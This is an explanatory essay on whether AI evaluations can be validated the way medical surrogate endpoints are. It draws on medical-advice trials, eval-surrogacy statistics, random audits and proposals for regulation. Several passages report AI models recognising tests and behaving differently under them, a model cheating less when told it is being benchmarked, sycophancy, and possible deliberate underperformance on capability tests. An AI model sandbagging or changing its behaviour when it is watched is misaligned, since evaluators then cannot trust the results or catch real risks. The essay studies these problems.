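These are good results, but the clinical experiment used another AI model as its reference because physicians could not review thousands of notes. The theory also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that one usually can't verify this. Finally, someone has to know the right answer, which is easy for a trivia question but much harder when a user asks whether to leave a marriage, where flattery could do the most damage.

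### People who asked a language model about symptoms

A model can give excellent answers and still fail to help the person who asks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested this in an Oxford-led study that randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four arms. Three arms each used a different language model: GPT-4o (in a version earlier than the flattering one), Llama 3 and Command R+. People in the control arm could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

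Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per arm.

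They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants given a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which was about 43% of the time overall.

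People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, people frequently didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one without medical knowledge. The models could also be erratic. Two people described a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

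Standard tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario had no visible relation to how well real people did.

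User approval was no better as a guide. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more willing to recommend language models for medical purposes.

This result looks more like evacetrapib, which more than doubled HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, than like encainide. The models scored well on exams, but that didn't lead to better decisions. Participants who used them were also worse at naming conditions, which is more worrying, but a patient who goes to the right place for care will usually see someone who can make the diagnosis. The participants weren't ill, and a good decision about a written scenario is itself only a surrogate for better health. The control group could use the internet, so a model might still help someone with no other source of advice.

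The three models date from 2024, and newer ones know more medicine, but new trials are needed to show whether their users also do better. Outside medicine, a gap between scores and useful work remained in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee, though falling short of that standard is far from doing harm.

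### When the subject can recognise the test

Unlike heart rhythm recorded by a Holter monitor, giving in a dictator game may increase because volunteers know that researchers will see how much they give. In the mouse experiment, many of the students doubted that the shocks were real. Placebos don't solve this problem, because they hide which treatment people are getting but not that they are being watched.

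A language model could behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* compares this risk to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran until they were over. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could learn to behave this way without anyone intending it, because it learns whatever behavior its training rewards.

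Developers now report signs of this in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left the full results of one set of tests out of a system card. It explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so its behaviour might not represent how it would act in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that another model showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable, and that readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

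This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.8%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. The successor would look much safer but would misbehave just as often in real use.

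How far this happens in practice is unclear. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. The figure for earlier models was 32% to 36%. The forum writer cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because recognising a test is not a problem if the model behaves the same way.

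*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines whether a model behaves differently when told that it is being tested, using a task that invited cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when a line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark, while its predecessor's behavior hardly changed. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result also may not hold when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

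### What AI developers can do that drug companies can't

AI developers have some large advantages over people who run drug trials. They can put the same question to a model a thousand times, then change one word and ask again. They can restore an earlier version for everyone in a day, whereas the FDA's quickest contested withdrawal of an accelerated approval took seven months. Trials with people can also be quick and cheap. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, and their participants cost £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total.

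Developers can also add a test once they know what they missed. OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evals part of its release process, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the model before it, though slightly more likely to be discouraging or preachy. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests on cases that users had flagged and a simulation based on OpenAI's own internal use of its coding agent. Tests built from real use should be harder for a model to recognise than invented scenarios about blackmail.

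Real use of AI systems can be measured quickly, but monitoring after release was still underdeveloped, according to a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology described in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The report found no settled methods or even common terms. Most of the effort goes into tests before release.

Speed also helps only with effects that appear quickly. Users noticed the flattery in a weekend because it was blatant. After a year, a slightly flattering model might leave people a little more stubborn or more dependent on it, even as they liked it more. To detect that, a company would have to keep a random group of users on the old version for months and compare the two groups on something other than enjoyment.

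## Can an AI test be validated as a surrogate endpoint is?

An AI test can be validated as a surrogate endpoint for routine changes to a product, if the company has tried a few hundred similar changes on real users and kept the results. Few companies have published such a validation, and the published findings are mixed. Nobody can validate a test for catastrophic harms, because there are no past outcomes to check it against.

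In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) adapts the statistics of drug surrogates to AI products. Each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, is treated as a clinical trial. The surrogate is the change's effect on the eval score, and the final outcome is its effect on what users do, which the company measures in a live test by giving different users different versions. An eval is a safe basis for release only if it has trial-level surrogacy, meaning that a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on what users do.

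Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, uses the example of a language model that answers customers' questions. In the eval, a second language model judges whether each reply in a sample solves the problem within company policy. The live outcome is the share of problems solved without a human taking over or the customer writing again within seven days.

### Why agreement with human raters isn't enough

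Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with people's. That is worth doing, but a company deciding whether to release a system faces a different question.

| What the developer compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| The judge's marks and human marks on the same replies | Whether the judge grades as people do |
| Eval scores and human preferences for a range of models | Whether the eval ranks models as people do |
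| Score and outcome for each user in one experiment | Whether the score accounts for the effect in that experiment |
| Effects on the score and on users across many past changes | Whether a change that raises the score will help users |

Suppose the judge and the human raters agree on every reply, and both prefer thorough ones. Adding a step that customers need and adding three paragraphs that nobody reads would both raise the score, but only the first would solve more problems.

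Prentice's criterion doesn't reliably show whether a score is a good surrogate either. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the score meets the criterion exactly in every experiment, yet a change's effect on the score doesn't indicate whether the change helps or harms users. In a second case, the score fails the criterion in every experiment, but the effects of changes on the score perfectly predict their effects on users.

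A judge can also be fairly accurate and still add nothing to what a developer already knows. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges graded 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test for a known software bug. The researchers checked the agents' tests against the real fix, which neither the agents nor the judges had seen. The four smaller judges' grades added no clear information beyond the test's result on the unfixed code and the attempt's cost. The largest judge's grades raised the chance of ranking a good attempt above a bad one by five percentage points, but simple counts of the agent's actions could provide most of that gain.

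### From past changes to a release rule

The company first collects the two effects, on the eval and on users, for each past change. Both are noisy, because an eval has a limited number of questions and a live test a limited number of users. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points), and noise adds 1. The true effects on problems solved have a variance of 0.09, and noise adds another 0.09. The covariance, which measures how the two effects move together, is 0.465 with or without the noise, provided the errors in the two tests are unrelated. *R*² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances:

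$$\text{true } R^2 = \frac{0.465^2}{4 \times 0.09} = 0.60 \qquad \text{observed } R^2 = \frac{0.465^2}{5 \times 0.18} = 0.24$$

Noise can therefore make a good eval look nearly useless. But the company knows roughly how noisy each test was, so it can subtract the noise and recover the 0.60.

It can then predict what a new change will do. If the change raises the eval score by *x* points,

$$\text{predicted gain in problems solved} = 0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

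Here 0.05 is the average live effect of past changes, 0.5 is their average eval gain, and 0.093 is the covariance divided by the noisy eval variance (0.465/5). True live effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. To keep the risk of releasing a useless or harmful change to 10%, the prediction must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. The surrogate threshold effect for this eval, the gain needed to reach that prediction, is 2.94 points.

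By the same reasoning, the company can reject a change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more. It runs a live test on any change that falls between the two thresholds. In the example, the company releases 14% of changes on the eval alone, rejects 6% and tests the other 80%. Only about 5% of the released changes turn out useless or harmful, because many of them raise the score well above the release threshold.

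The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It would be 5.18 points if the eval were twice as noisy, and 1.85 if the true *R*² were 0.9. It also depends on how good the average change is. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, only about 12% of the company's live tests end with a positive result that it ships. If the average change in Schultzberg's example lowered the share of problems solved by 0.1 points, instead of raising it by 0.05, the threshold would be about 4.6 points.

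All these figures come from an invented product, and a real company would have to estimate its own. In simulations with a 5% target, a rule based on 100 past changes exceeded the target 20% of the time, and one based on 400 changes did so 6% of the time. Medicine rarely has even 20 trials to compare, so a company that runs hundreds of live tests has an advantage.

The changes have to be comparable, though. Suppose new models usually improve both the score and the outcome, and prompt edits usually worsen both. A graph of all the changes together will slope upwards even if the score doesn't predict the outcome among the models or among the edits. Schultzberg gives an example where the *R*² is zero within each group and 0.81 across the pooled groups.

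Past records can also mislead if a company ran live tests only on changes that had already done well on an eval. The noise correction can then go badly wrong and make the relationship look perfect. Many companies probably have records like that. Schultzberg offers a fix, but it requires knowing the old selection rule.

### A judge that misreads the new version

Making an eval longer reduces ordinary noise but not the judge's bias. For example, a new version might give more correct replies, but in a style that makes the judge slightly worse at recognising them.

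| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 63% | 65% |
| Correct replies that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong replies that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| All replies that the judge passes | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25, and adding more questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

If the judge had made the same errors on both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points. Such errors do little harm, because they shrink every gain by the same 15% and developers can adjust the release rule to allow for that. To find out whether the judge's errors differ between versions, developers need people to mark samples from both. This matters most when they switch models, since language models are known to give their own writing higher scores.

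### What happened with real products

Schultzberg tried the method on experiments from the news site Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click. Across 183 experiments, the corrected *R*² was 0.023. A headline could be released without a live test only if it gained 134 points, which was impossible on the 100-point scale, so every change went to a live test.

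The eval and the outcome were mismatched on purpose. A headline that gives the point away may well get fewer clicks, so a weak relationship is unsurprising. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise can't explain the result. The exercise shows that the rule doesn't easily pass an irrelevant eval, but it doesn't show how often a relevant one would pass.

A report on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, is closer to a real test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 20 candidate models on five offline tests with their results in live use. No relationship was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On one test, models with higher scores tended to have more suggestions accepted but also more dismissed, so the score may partly have measured how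 often a model made suggestions.

This is weak evidence against the tests, because the researchers analysed two phases of development separately, with at most ten experiments in each. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, even if it is the only one tested. They also found that changing the editor but not the model cut dismissed suggestions by 22%, an effect that an eval of the model alone would not have measured.

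The Brazilian bank Nubank had a better experience with simulated conversations. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that results in simulation correlated strongly with results with customers. This is encouraging for customer support, where a simulation can copy the task closely, but it doesn't justify trusting a different eval for a different product.

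### Why companies need random audits

Once a company starts releasing changes based on the eval alone, it stops learning whether the eval still works. In the support example, live tests now cover only changes that moved the score by less than about 3 points in either direction. If big gains on the eval stop helping customers, perhaps because the developers have learned how to get high scores from the judge, the company has no data to detect this.

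In Schultzberg's simulation of this, from the seventh round of changes, pushing the true eval gain beyond 2 points made the live outcome worse. The company kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes without a live test, and 31% of those releases were useless or harmful, three times the promised 10%. The live tests it still ran revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

The company can remedy this by picking some releases at random and running a live test on them anyway. This doesn't have to delay the release, because the company only needs to keep some users on the old version for comparison. When the company audited 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. The number of useless or harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

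Under the rule, about 29 of 150 changes need no live test, but auditing 40% of the releases adds back about eight tests. The company therefore runs roughly 14% fewer live tests than if it had tested every change. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than readers might expect from the phrase "ship on evals alone".

### Is the live outcome the right one?

Clicks, time spent and repeat visits are also surrogates for whether a product benefits people, and they can mislead, as thumbs-up ratings did with GPT-4o. Suppose effects on an eval score correlate at 0.77 with effects on engagement, as in Schultzberg's example, and effects on engagement correlate at 0.5 with effects on wellbeing. If the eval is related to wellbeing only through engagement, effects on the eval score correlate at 0.39 with effects on wellbeing, an *R*² of 0.15.

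Users' opinions can mislead even when the users are professionals. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which health workers preferred notes they had written with a language model's help, but the model did not make them better at deciding which patients needed tests.

Success rates in live use can favour the worse model. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which 100 people ask each of two models for a routine email. Both produce something usable 90% of the time. The first model's emails are mostly generic, so most people return with another routine request, whereas the second's are mostly excellent, so most people return with something harder. The second model succeeds at 70% of hard requests and the first at 30%, but the second's success rate over both rounds is lower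 (81% against 87%) because it gets many more hard requests.

An eval that gave both models the same questions would have identified the better one. So when an eval and a live test disagree, the eval isn't always wrong. Li recommends reporting success separately for each type of task, along with how users' requests changed. Without this breakdown, a company could reject a sound eval because it failed to predict a misleading outcome.

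### Catastrophes and new kinds of model

The method needs past changes that helped or harmed people by different amounts. If no release has caused a catastrophe, the effects on catastrophes are all zero, and calculating *R*² would require dividing by zero. Even after 200 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 1.5% per release, using the upper 95% confidence limit.

Developers therefore argue for safety instead by testing a model on an easier task, such as a step in designing a weapon, that it would have to master before it could do the dangerous one. If it fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous task. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this argument assumes that the model can't cause the harm without mastering the easier task. It also assumes that the testers have got the best performance out of the model, which may not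 be true if the model is deliberately underperforming.

Barnett and Thiergart, who were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think experts might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because experts can study the methods people use. They see no way at present to justify them for AI systems that act on their own and might find ways to cause harm that nobody has thought of. Testers could earn trust by making forecasts that come true, but they may have few generations of models to make forecasts about before a dangerous one appears.

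Even for everyday outcomes, a new model may not behave like the old ones. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study a related shortcut, replacing the human participants in a live test with language models. They conclude that nobody can verify that this substitution works for a truly novel change, so the shortcut has the least support where it would be most useful. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* adds that the case for substitution weakens the further a change departs from anything tested before.

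Evals have much the same problem as surrogates do with a new class of drug. A company can collect 200 prompt edits in a year or two. If it releases four major models a year, it would need 50 years to collect 200 models, and it would learn little about the latest models from the earliest ones.

### Rules borrowed from medicine

Several groups want AI developers to justify their tests much as drug companies must justify a surrogate. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose requiring developers to state, before deploying AI for critical uses such as healthcare, which claims their evals support and why the evals are good evidence for them. For example, high marks on a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry support the claim that a system can answer such questions, but not the claim that it can reason scientifically in general.

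For healthcare, Raman and colleagues propose a standard form for test makers to declare a test's assumptions, and a series of stages loosely modelled on the phases of drug trials. Developers would first check whether the test resembles real conversations, then run studies to see what people do with the answers. To show why both stages matter, Raman and colleagues reanalysed the Oxford-led study of medical advice.

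| Condition | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, scenario written by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, one message written by a patient | 83% |
| Model in a conversation with a patient | 64% |
| Patient's own answer after the conversation | 34% |

A more realistic test could account for the first 31 points of the drop. The other 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, which only a study with people can measure. The split is rough because it comes from one study and the last step includes whatever the earlier steps did not explain.

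*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on what happens after release. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped doctors discover that Covid vaccines could inflame the heart muscle, especially in boys and young men. Weidinger and colleagues want similar monitoring for AI, and public institutions with the money to do it.

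Cost is one objection to validating AI tests, but running them costs little compared with a drug trial. Running one broad set of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Raman and colleagues add that a small sample of real conversations is enough to check whether a test resembles real use.

A more serious difficulty is that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no stated use. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended use makes it hard even to define what to measure. Rules for particular uses, such as medical advice, avoid much of this problem but don't cover the model's other uses.

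Others object that benchmarks have served AI research well for decades. Raman and colleagues agree for fields such as coding, where they think tests represent real use. The Copilot results suggest that they concede too much, since even in coding the offline scores didn't clearly predict what programmers would accept.

A declaration can also become a formality, like the reporting rules for medical surrogates. Raman and colleagues admit that nobody has yet tested whether their form improves decisions. It would help if outside experts had to review the answers, as Barnett and Thiergart propose.

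Barnett and Thiergart go furthest, arguing that if regulators rely on evals, development should stop whenever a developer can't justify the assumptions behind them. They also say that nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions for AI systems that act on their own. The rule would therefore amount to a pause for the most capable models, which someone who thinks the danger is remote will consider far too much to give up. Regulators who don't want a pause could adopt a weaker part of the proposal, which lets developers keep running the tests but not cite them as proof of safety until they have justified the assumptions.
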